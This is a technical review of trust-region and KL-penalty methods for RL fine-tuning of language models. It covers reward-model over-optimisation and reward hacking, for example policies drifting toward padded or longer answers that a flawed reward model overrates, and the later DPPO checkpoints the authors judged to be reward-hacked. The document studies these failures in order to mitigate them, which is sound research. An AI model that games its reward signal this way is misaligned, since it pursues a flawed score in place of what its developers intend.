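QUATRO differs from GRPO in how it approaches the target. Its program multiplies each answer's gradient by $\rho\,(a_i - \log\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the probability ratio for the whole answer. With two right answers out of eight, training raises a right answer's probability until it is 1.25 times the old one. Above that point, the multiplier becomes negative and the gradient lowers the probability. When Lee and colleagues removed the $\log\rho$ term from a run with a loose limit and repeated updates, the KL divergence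 spiked and the reward collapsed.

A limit on the divergence over whole answers is strict, since 0.01 nats over a thousand tokens averages only 0.00001 nats per token. By Pinsker's inequality, this limit keeps the total variation over whole answers below about 0.07, so the average reward on that prompt can fall by at most about 0.07 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. This guarantee is much more useful than the worst-case bounds for token-level limits on long answers, but it holds only if the model stays within the limit. QUATRO never checks this, and updates for other prompts can push the model past the limit because they change the same parameters.

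### QUATRO's results: accuracy and variety

The experiments trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on the MATH dataset with verifiable rewards. The table gives the percentage of problems that the models solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts, averaged across six benchmarks.

| Model | Method | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 31.7 | 64.4 |
| 1.5 billion | GSPO | 32.2 | 60.9 |
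| 1.5 billion | QUATRO, $\delta = 0.1$ | 32.6 | 63.7 |
| 1.5 billion | QUATRO, $\delta = 0.01$ | 31.0 | 65.8 |
| 1.5 billion | QUATRO, $\delta = 0.001$ | 29.7 | 68.7 |
| 7 billion | GSPO | 40.1 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | QUATRO, $\delta = 0.01$ | 40.1 | 71.7 |
| 7 billion | QUATRO, $\delta = 0.001$ | 37.8 | 73.4 |

A tight limit kept the answers more varied, which helped when the model had many attempts but lowered its accuracy on a single one. Some of this variety may come from the reference penalty rather than the trust region. Reducing $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the advantages about ten times smaller but leaves the penalty's coefficient at 0.001, so the pull towards the starting model becomes about ten times as strong relative to the reward.

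Lee and colleagues also counted distinct correct solutions among 256 attempts at each problem in MATH500, using word overlap to decide which solutions were the same. QUATRO produced 97 on average, compared with 27 for GSPO. But GPG, a plain policy-gradient method without clipping, produced 73, so dropping clipping may account for much of the difference.

QUATRO stayed stable when the learning rate was ten times as high or when training reused each batch up to five times. GSPO became unstable in both cases, but its limit was extremely loose. GSPO clips the geometric mean of an answer's token ratios, here to between 0.8 and 1.2, so a thousand-token answer reaches the upper limit only when its log-probability has risen by 182 nats. In the two-of-eight example, QUATRO's target for a right answer is a rise of 0.22 nats. The comparison therefore supports having an effective limit, but it can't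 show that QUATRO's limit is better than well-tuned clipping.

### The three methods compared

| | DPPO | TROLL | QUATRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Estimated total variation or KL divergence | KL divergence | KL divergence |
| Where | Each token | Each token | Whole answers to each prompt |
| Beyond the limit | Drops outward gradients | Projects the distribution and pulls the network towards it | Reverses the gradient of an answer that has passed its target |
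| Extra cost | Negligible for the binary estimate; 20 stored log-probabilities per position for top-K | Usually 5–10 stored probabilities per position, plus a search for each projected token | One search per prompt |
| Tasks | Mathematics, puzzles, conversation | Mathematics, code | Mathematics, code |
| Reward | Verifiable and learned | Verifiable | Verifiable |

None of these methods needs an extra pass through the model, so they avoid the computation that rules out TRPO for many developers. TROLL's extra computation depends on the size of the vocabulary rather than the number of parameters, so it matters less as models grow. Lee and colleagues measured almost the same total training time for QUATRO as for GSPO.

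The evidence doesn't establish which of the three methods works best, because the main experiments compare each one with clipped baselines, not with the other two, and use different models, data and settings. DPPO has the strongest results on large models, and its binary version is the simplest to add to an existing program. TROLL was compared with baselines across the widest range of algorithms and model families.

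### DPPO with a learned reward

Only DPPO's developers also trained on a learned reward. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for conversation, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model. In both cases, DPPO raised the reward model's score faster and higher than GRPO did.

In a further run with the Qwen3 model, they also measured performance on AlpacaEval, the chat benchmark used to test REBEL. The table shows the results after 150 steps.

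| Model | Reward-model score | Win rate, adjusted for length | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 59.4% | 69.4% | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 36.7 | 77.1% | 72.2% | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 51.3 | 80.9% | 79.9% | 2,003 |

By step 450, DPPO's reward-model score had risen to 70.3 and GRPO's to 45.2, but later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval than the one at step 150. Qi and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking and therefore reported the earlier checkpoint, which means they used AlpacaEval both to choose the model and to evaluate it. DPPO kept the optimisation stable throughout, but they still needed an outside measure of quality to tell when to stop.

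## What limits on distance can do about an inaccurate reward model

Limiting the size of each update does not prevent over-optimisation, as DPPO's later checkpoints suggest. Making an update smaller reduces the improvement and the effect of reward errors in the same proportion. A limit on distance from the reference policy can cap the total damage, provided the errors aren't too extreme, but it also caps the possible improvement and does not make the reward model more accurate.

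### Why smaller updates don't remove reward error

Suppose the reward model stays fixed during training and gives an answer the score $r = v + e$, where $v$ is the true reward and $e$ is the error. An update from $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ to $\pi$ changes the averages of these three quantities by $\Delta R$, $\Delta V$ and $\Delta E$, which must also add up:

$$\Delta V = \Delta R - \Delta E, \qquad \Delta E = \sum_y \big[\pi(y \mid x) - \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)\big]\, e(x,y).$$

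The true reward therefore changes by the change in score minus the change in average error. The definition of total variation then gives

$$|\Delta E| \le 2 \max|e| \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{old}}).$$

This bound is a direct derivation from the definitions, not a result quoted from a paper.

For small steps, total variation, the gain in score and the reward error all grow in proportion to the length of the step, while the error of TRPO's surrogate objective grows with the square of the length. A step one-tenth as long therefore has a hundredth of the surrogate error, but a tenth of the gain and a tenth of the reward error. Small steps make the surrogate reliable, but they don't reduce the reward error relative to the gain.

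Suppose a policy writes concise and padded answers equally often. Concise answers have a true reward of 1.0 and a reward-model score of 1.0, while padded answers have a true reward of 0.8 and a score of 1.5. An update that moves 0.1 of the probability from concise to padded answers raises the average score by 0.05 and lowers the average true reward by 0.02. An update a tenth as large makes both changes a tenth as large. TRPO's line search would accept either update if it stayed within the KL limit, because it checks only the KL divergence and the surrogate for the score.

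The direction of the step decides whether the answers improve. If the policy could change each answer's probability freely, a small natural gradient step would multiply it by about $1 + \eta(r - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average score and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The true reward would then change by

$$\Delta V \approx \eta\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}(v, r).$$

The covariance is positive if the current policy's better answers tend to score higher than its worse ones. Shortening the step reduces $\eta$ but can't change the covariance's sign. With the same reward model, the covariance can go from positive to negative during training because the policy's answers change.

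A limit on total variation over whole answers still caps how far the true reward can fall in one update, which gives developers time to react. But this helps only if someone measures the true reward often enough to notice the fall.

### How small updates add up

The distance that a policy travels in many updates depends on whether their directions agree. If the Fisher matrix $F$ stayed constant, the KL divergence after a series of steps $\Delta_1, \Delta_2, \dots$ would be

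$$\tfrac12 \Big(\sum_i \Delta_i\Big)^{\!\top} F \Big(\sum_i \Delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \tfrac12\, \Delta_i^\top F \Delta_i + \sum_{i<j} \Delta_i^\top F \Delta_j.$$

Suppose a policy takes 100 steps of 0.01 nats each. If every pair of steps is orthogonal under the Fisher metric, the last sum is zero and the total divergence is 1 nat. If all the steps point in the same direction, the policy travels 100 times as far as in one step, and the divergence is $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$ nats. If every pair has a cosine of only 0.1, the total is already 10.9 nats.

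Sampling noise tends to push successive steps in unrelated directions, but a steady bias in the reward model, such as a preference for long answers, pushes them the same way at every update, just as a genuine signal does. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that without a reference penalty, the KL divergence from the initial model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Steps in a shared direction produce this quadratic growth, whereas orthogonal steps would produce linear growth. Both rates are approximations, because the Fisher matrix of a real policy changes during training.

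### The penalty towards the reference policy

A reference penalty limits the accumulated distance. Its objective, the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, has an exact solution. For each prompt, the objective can take the form

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

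The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the optimum multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 7.4 when $\beta = 0.5$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. At the lower value, a one-point error in the reward model can almost completely determine which answer the policy writes.

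REBEL's target has the same form, except that it starts from the old policy. If training began at the reference policy and reached the target exactly at each of $k$ updates, the final policy would be proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{k\eta r}$, which is the optimum under a reference penalty with $\beta = 1/(k\eta)$. For example, twenty exact updates with $\eta = 0.5$ give the same policy as a penalty with $\beta = 0.1$. In this ideal case, stopping early and adding a penalty select from the same family of policies. A neural network trained on samples matches these policies only approximately.

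A coefficient suited to one reward model may not suit another, because $r$ and $\beta$ enter the formula only as $r/\beta$. Doubling every score therefore has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) dealt with this by adjusting the coefficient during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes. Their method is much like PPO's adaptive penalty, but it measures divergence from the reference policy instead of the old policy. With a KL target, a developer doesn't have to know the scale of the scores, but does have to decide how far the policy can safely move from the reference.

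### Where the true reward peaks

The 2022 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (a different Gao from the REBEL paper's) measured that distance in an artificial setting, where a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the study used most of these labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. It then used PPO to train a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a smaller model, while the gold model scored the policy's answers to track the true reward.

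In these runs, the true reward rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d),$$

where $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ are fitted constants, unrelated to the penalty coefficient. They note that the formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}} - 1}$. The table gives an illustration with $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}} = 0.4$.

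| KL from the initial policy | True reward, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| 1 nat | 1.0 |
| 5 nats | 1.5 |
| 20 nats | 1.8 (peak) |
| 50 nats | 1.5 |
| 100 nats | 0.8 |
| 148 nats | 0.0 |

On this curve, updates of 0.01 nats that all point in the same direction would take the policy past the peak after about 45 steps. Halving their length would delay this to about 90 steps, but the peak would still be at 20 nats, and it would be no higher.

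The safe distance depends heavily on the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}$ was almost the same for reward models of all sizes, while $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ fell steadily as the reward model grew. In the illustration, lowering $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats. A KL target that suits one reward model may therefore be far too strict or too loose for another. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers and gained less from training than a smaller one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

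Random error can't explain the fall in true reward. If errors are independent of quality and both follow normal distributions, true reward rises by a fixed share of any gain in score (half, if the variances are equal), so it would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training comparisons, and the reward model then keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

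Gao and colleagues also tested the reference penalty. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the small reward model's score but didn't measurably raise the true reward, so the extra score was error. The penalty otherwise acted like early stopping, making the policy settle at a shorter distance on the same curve. This agrees with the ideal calculation above, although they warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

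PPO's objective discourages large moves from a recent policy, which indirectly slows the drift from the initial one. Gao and colleagues report that this indirect effect seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty on distance from the initial policy, but they do not know why. They did not run a controlled comparison of the two limits, so the result only hints that the path a policy takes may matter as well as its distance from the start.

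KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, achieved a similar gain to PPO with far less KL divergence. A policy can accumulate KL divergence through changes that affect neither the score nor the quality, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a lot. A threshold found with one training method therefore can't simply be reused with another.

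### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty gives no protection against some kinds of error in the reward model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

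We can construct such a policy by raising the total probability of answers that score above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, so that these answers contribute at least $c$ to the average score. Suppose that $c = 10$ and that the reference policy's score exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the result when that probability is $e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL if the tail is $t^{-3}$ | KL if the tail is $e^{-t}$ |
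|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 nats | about 10 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 nats | about 10 nats |

With the heavier tail, the policy can gain 10 points with almost no KL divergence by slightly raising the probability of answers that are rare enough and score high enough. If those scores come from errors, the true reward hardly changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. No positive coefficient makes the penalty large enough to offset the gain, and $Z(x)$ in the formula for the optimum is infinite.

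When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the penalty works much better. The factor $e^{(v+e)/\beta}$ is the product of $e^{v/\beta}$ and $e^{e/\beta}$, so the optimum favours good answers exactly as strongly as it would without errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward then rises without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, provided it has no upper bound. The argument requires $Z(x)$ to be finite for every $\beta$, so the tails must fall faster than any exponential.

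Tests by Kwa and colleagues suggest that current reward models are on the safe side of this distinction. Starling, a seven-billion-parameter reward model, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence they found in 1% of answers would raise the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. They could not search every sequence, so rarer and higher scores may exist. But policy-gradient training uses only sampled answers, and a policy would almost never sample an answer with a probability of one in a billion.

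Over-optimisation happens even when the reward model's errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think this is because the errors aren't independent of quality, since answers with high errors also tend to be bad. In one of their examples, the true reward follows a normal distribution, and the reward model is right on average at every level of quality and makes errors only on answers of middling quality. Selecting for higher and higher scores then favours middling answers with large errors, so the true reward stops rising.

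They also argue that a controller holding the KL divergence at a fixed target may be worse than a fixed coefficient if errors are heavy-tailed. The policy can make its errors more extreme and still stay at the target by letting ordinary answers get worse. They support this with a simple model, not a proof. Bounding the scores would remove heavy tails, but would also remove information in tasks such as trading, where the true reward has extreme values.

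### Penalties that grow faster for rare answers

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which penalises a large increase in a rare answer's probability much more heavily:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right].$$

Two changes with the same KL divergence can have very different chi-squared divergences. Raising the probability of a common kind of answer from 0.5 to 0.7 gives a KL divergence of 0.082 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 0.16. Raising the probability of a strange kind of answer from one in a million to one in a hundred gives the same KL divergence but a chi-squared divergence of 100. The reward model has probably seen many answers of the common kind and none of the strange kind.

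The theory behind the proposal starts from the correlation $\rho$ between score and true reward among the reference policy's answers. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_v} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_r} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\Delta V$ and $\Delta R$ are now the total changes since the reference policy, and $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_r$ are the standard deviations of the true reward and the score under it. If $\rho = 0.8$ and the chi-squared divergence is 1, the true reward must have improved once the score has risen by more than 0.6 standard deviations. A developer can estimate everything in this test except $\rho$, which requires some measurements of the true reward.

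For small steps, the square root of the chi-squared divergence grows in proportion to the step, so the gain and the possible harm stay proportional under this bound too. However, when the errors have a finite variance, the average error can change by at most their standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so even with heavy tails the policy can't raise it by a large amount while the divergence stays near zero. In the example with a tail of $t^{-3}$, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 at the lower threshold and 100 million at the higher one.

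In a test on language models, a small reward model supplied the score and a larger one supplied the true reward. The table gives medians over five seeds, using the best coefficient for each penalty.

| Training | True reward | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.37 | |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

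The results for the two penalties differ by less than the variation between seeds of the KL runs, although the chi-squared penalty gave more consistent results. Results with and without a penalty differ by more than 7 points. Laidlaw and colleagues selected the coefficients using the true reward, so these figures show the best each penalty can do rather than what a developer would get without knowing the true reward.

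For a model that acts over many steps, they also recommend comparing the situations that the two policies reach, not just their actions in each situation. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy whose doses were close to the reference policy's still led to dangerous glucose levels, because small differences accumulated. KL and chi-squared penalties on the doses did not improve the true reward there, but penalties on the distribution of situations did. The two approaches are equivalent for a language model that writes a single answer, but they differ once the model uses tools or holds a long conversation.

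### Keeping to answers the reward model knows

Distance from the starting model only indirectly indicates where the reward model is accurate. The reward model's training data may include good answers that the starting model rarely writes, and a KL penalty discourages these along with answers unlike any in that data. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore try to identify directly which answers resemble the training data.

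Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) trains the reward model both to score answers as usual and to predict the next token in the answers from the comparison data. If the policy writes a token that the reward model predicts would not occur, BSPO gives that token the lowest possible value, and PPO then trains the policy to avoid it. Other tokens keep their usual values, so the policy can move far from the starting model as long as it writes the kind of text that the reward model has seen. A network never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice BSPO needs a cut-off below which a token counts as ruled out.

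Dai and colleagues tested whether scores are less reliable for answers containing such tokens. They compared answers written during training with answers by the initial model, using a larger reward model as the judge. The small reward model picked the same answer as the larger one in 75.91% of pairs when the new answer contained no unsupported tokens, and in 58.10% when it contained at least one. The share of answers with unsupported tokens also rose during ordinary training.

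They then trained a seven-billion-parameter policy against reward models of three sizes. BSPO reached the highest true reward each time, and it kept improving at KL divergences where policies trained with KL penalties had begun to over-optimise. But the method can't correct errors on familiar text, where the reward model still ranked about a quarter of pairs wrongly. The paper proves steady improvement only for the learned reward within the supported region, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the true reward will rise.

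BSPO did less well in a later test by Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), reported in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a half-billion-parameter policy, and BSPO's true reward peaked below that of plain PPO. Their reward model agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs, so there may have been less error for BSPO to prevent. They also used a much smaller policy and their own implementation, so the cause is uncertain.

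### The argument for changing the reward

Wang and colleagues make a more general objection to distance limits, which is that they still maximise a wrong reward, only over a smaller set of policies. A KL limit reduces how much damage the reward model's errors can do, but training still pushes the policy toward whatever the model overrates within the permitted distance. They call the penalty a last-resort hedge and argue for correcting the training signal first. One way is to retrain or reweight the reward model. Their own method leaves the model unchanged and accounts for its possible errors.

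Suppose that the scores of all answers to a prompt may be wrong by a total of $\delta$. Standard robust optimisation chooses the policy whose reward is highest in the worst case. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ and $r_i$ its score, this means maximising

$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i.$$

The penalty depends only on the largest probability, so the policy spreads its answers out with little regard to their ranking. Wang and colleagues instead minimise the worst-case regret, which is how much worse the policy does than the best policy for the same corrected scores. This means maximising

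$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i - \max_i\,(r_i - \delta \pi_i).$$

Under the regret method, an answer needs protection only if its score is high and its probability is low. Suppose three answers have scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5, and $\delta = 3$. The standard method gives each a probability of one-third, even the one with the low score. The regret method gives them 52%, 46% and 2%. It splits nearly all the probability between the first two because their scores are close enough that they could easily be in the wrong order.

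A program can't list every possible answer, so the practical version adds a bonus to the scores of sampled answers and otherwise runs GRPO. It also increases $\delta$ as the policy moves away from the reference, on the assumption that the reward model becomes less reliable there, so KL divergence still serves as an estimate of how wrong the scores might be.

The table gives each method's highest true reward during training, relative to the start and averaged over five seeds.

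| Method | Peak true reward | Learned reward at that point | KL at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard robust method | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 nats |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 nats |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 nats |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 nats |
| Regret method | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 nats |

Wang and colleagues did not include a run with a reference penalty. If a penalty only acts like early stopping, it could not have raised GRPO's peak above 1.27, because that figure is already taken at the best stopping point. The regret method's 1.43 would then be a real improvement. If the penalty also changes the path of training, as it may at other settings, it might have raised the peak, and the comparison needs the missing run. The result comes from one small policy, and the largest gain in true reward was little more than half the gain in learned reward.

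Wang and colleagues also cite two large training runs that used no KL penalty. However, both trained models to reason, and the one that used PPO had rule-based rewards, for which the penalty matters less.

### The case for keeping the penalty

Despite their objection, Wang and colleagues also give a good theoretical reason for a KL penalty. For any $\lambda > 0$, the average size of the reward model's errors on the new policy's answers satisfies

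$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| \le \frac1\lambda \Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\, e^{\lambda |e|}\Big].$$

The last term depends only on the reference policy, so as the policy trains, the KL divergence is the only part of the bound that changes. If the size of the errors under the reference policy varies no more widely than a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the best choice of $\lambda$ gives

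$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}|e| + s\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

With $s = 0.5$, a policy's average error can exceed the reference policy's by at most 1 point at 2 nats from the reference, and by at most 2 points at 8 nats. A trust region around the old policy gives no such cap. The bound fails when errors are heavy-tailed, because the last term is then infinite.

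The experiments also support using a penalty rather than letting training run on without one. The policy that Laidlaw and colleagues trained without a penalty ended up far worse than the model it started from. Ackermann and colleagues saw the same with a language model as judge. Gao and colleagues' comparison with early stopping doesn't contradict these results, because early stopping also prevents a large loss, though only if someone knows when to stop.

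The penalty is easier to apply than most of the alternatives. It requires one extra forward pass to compute the reference policy's probabilities for the sampled tokens, but no information about which answers the reward model misjudges. BSPO requires a reward model with a second output, and the regret method requires an estimate of $\delta$, which Wang and colleagues obtained by comparing the learned reward with a stronger one on a small set of prompts. A developer can also use such a comparison to choose a KL target. Without the comparison, the developer does not know the distance at which the true reward peaks, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments the learned reward did not show when the policy had passed that distance.

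## Correcting the reward model as the policy moves

Limiting how far the policy moves keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. Developers can also update the reward model to fit the answers the policy now produces. They can reweight or adapt the existing comparisons, which needs no new labels, or collect new comparisons. In small experiments, both approaches usually improved the true reward, but some over-optimisation remained. Each update to the reward model also changes the objective that the policy is optimised for within the trust region.

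### Why more data from the starting model isn't enough

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) traces over-optimisation to a distribution mismatch. The reward model is trained to minimise its average error on the starting model's answers, but it then scores the current policy's answers during policy training.

This mismatch would be harmless with unlimited data and a reward model that could represent the true reward exactly. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so the data would eventually cover every answer, and the same parameters would be best for every policy. A reward model that can't represent the true reward will be wrong on some answers, and fitting it to the starting model's answers concentrates the errors on answers that the starting model rarely writes.

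Suppose the true reward is 2 for a 100-word answer, 3 for 200 or 300 words, and 2 for 400 words. The reward model can only add a fixed amount $w$ for every extra 100 words. Of the comparisons from the starting model, 99% pair a 100-word answer with a 200-word one, and 1% pair a 300-word answer with a 400-word one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges prefer the longer answer 73.1% of the time in the first kind of pair and 26.9% in the second.

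The best fit matches the average, 72.6%, which gives $w = 0.98$. More comparisons from the starting model only confirm this value. For a later policy with the two percentages reversed, the best value is $w = -0.98$, so the original reward model pushes that policy in the wrong direction. A reward model that could represent a curve would fit both kinds of pair and wouldn't need to change.

Real reward models are much more flexible than the one in the theory, so the theory can't show how much of their error comes from limited flexibility. Some of the error comes from having too few comparisons of rare answers, which would affect even a perfectly flexible model.

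### Weighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues propose off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), which refits the reward model to the old comparisons but gives each one a new weight. If $\pi_1$ is the starting model and $\pi_i$ the current policy, the weight is

$$w(x, y_w, y_l) = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}.$$

In expectation, the weighted average of the loss over the old comparisons equals the ordinary average over comparisons the current policy would generate. In the length example, the rare pairs get a weight of 99 and the common ones 1/99, and the refit gives $w = -0.98$ without new labels.

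Suppose both answers in a pair have 50 tokens, and training has raised the preferred answer's log-probability by 0.1 per token and lowered the other's by 0.04. The two probability ratios are $e^{5} = 148$ and $e^{-2} = 0.14$, so the weight is their product, $e^3$, or about 20. If training had raised both by 0.1 per token, the weight would be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and this one comparison could outweigh thousands of others.

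The weights become more uneven as the policy moves. If an answer's log-probability ratio follows a normal distribution and the KL divergence from the starting model is $D$, the average squared weight of a pair is $e^{4D}$. Dividing the number of comparisons by this average gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give about the same precision. The table shows effective sample sizes for the 278,496 comparisons in the language-model experiments.

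| KL from the starting model | Effective number of comparisons |
|---|---|
| 0 nats | 278,496 |
| 0.5 nats | about 37,700 |
| 1 nat | about 5,100 |
| 2 nats | about 93 |
| 3 nats | about 2 |

Even without the normal assumption, the average squared weight is at least $e^{2D}$. When $D$ is 10 nats, this lower bound is about 485 million, far more than the number of comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the refitted model's error also grows in proportion to the largest weight.

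They therefore compress the weights in the language-model experiments, using

$$\tilde w = \left(\frac{w}{0.9 + 0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}.$$

The fraction can't exceed 10, so the compressed weight can't exceed 1.0023. It can fall further below 1, but only slowly. A pair whose joint probability has fallen by a factor of $e^{100}$ still gets a weight of 0.905. The refit therefore gives most comparisons almost equal weight and makes only a small part of the correction the theory requires.

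### Summarisation and chatbot results

The full method trains a policy with PPO on 100,000 answers, refits the reward model and repeats. After each refit, it measures the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the starting model. It also resets the value network and the optimiser's averages. An eight-billion-parameter gold reward model labels the comparisons and evaluates the results.

The table gives the percentage of answers that the gold model preferred to the dataset's reference answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

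| Task and policy | Starting model | DPO | PPO | OCRM, one refit | OCRM, two refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO in place of PPO) | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
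| Chatbot, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

OCRM beat PPO in every row, by more on summaries than on chat. Only the first row averages over several seeds (three), so the chatbot differences of two to four points are weak evidence. In a further run on summaries, with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, two refits raised the win rate from PPO's 57.0% to 70.4%. Four refits reached 74.9%, only half a point more than three. Two refits added 19% to the total computing time, most of which goes into generating answers.

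The weights probably didn't cause most of this gain. In a single-seed ablation on summaries, PPO scored 59.6% and the full method 71.7%, but moving the penalty's starting point while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%. The ablations don't include a refit with equal weights, which would show what the weighting itself adds. Strengthening the weights by raising the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03, without the cap, lowered the win rate from 74.3% to 72.2%, still above PPO's 64.4% in the same test.

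The clearest support for the theory comes from a toy problem in which an action is a point on a plane and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. Ackermann and colleagues used the uncompressed weights for this problem. The true reward rose and then fell with the original reward model, but refitting the model twice brought the policy close to the best possible result. However, a plane has only two dimensions, so the weights stay far more manageable than they do for a 50-token answer.

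OCRM also requires the probability of each old answer under the model that wrote it. Developers who use public comparison data often don't have these probabilities.

### Adapting to new answers without labels

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) trains the reward model on the current policy's answers without asking anyone to compare them. Its method, DIAL, adds a second output to the reward model, a domain critic, which learns to tell the internal representations of the old, labelled answers from those of the new, unlabelled ones. The rest of the network learns to make the two sets indistinguishable while still ranking the labelled pairs correctly. If good new answers end up represented like good old ones, the reward model can rank the new answers too.

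DIAL measures the gap between the two sets by the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike KL divergence, this distance stays informative when the sets don't overlap. Wu and Choudhury give the bound

$$\text{error on new answers} \le \text{error on old answers} + \tfrac{K}{2}\, W_1,$$

where $K$ limits how quickly the score can change between similar answers. The bound has no term for a change in what judges prefer. In the length example, DIAL could match 300-word answers to 100-word ones and 400-word answers to 200-word ones. The distance would then be small, and the reward model would still wrongly prefer the longer answer. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that the network can find shortcuts of this kind and suggest more varied unlabelled data as a remedy.

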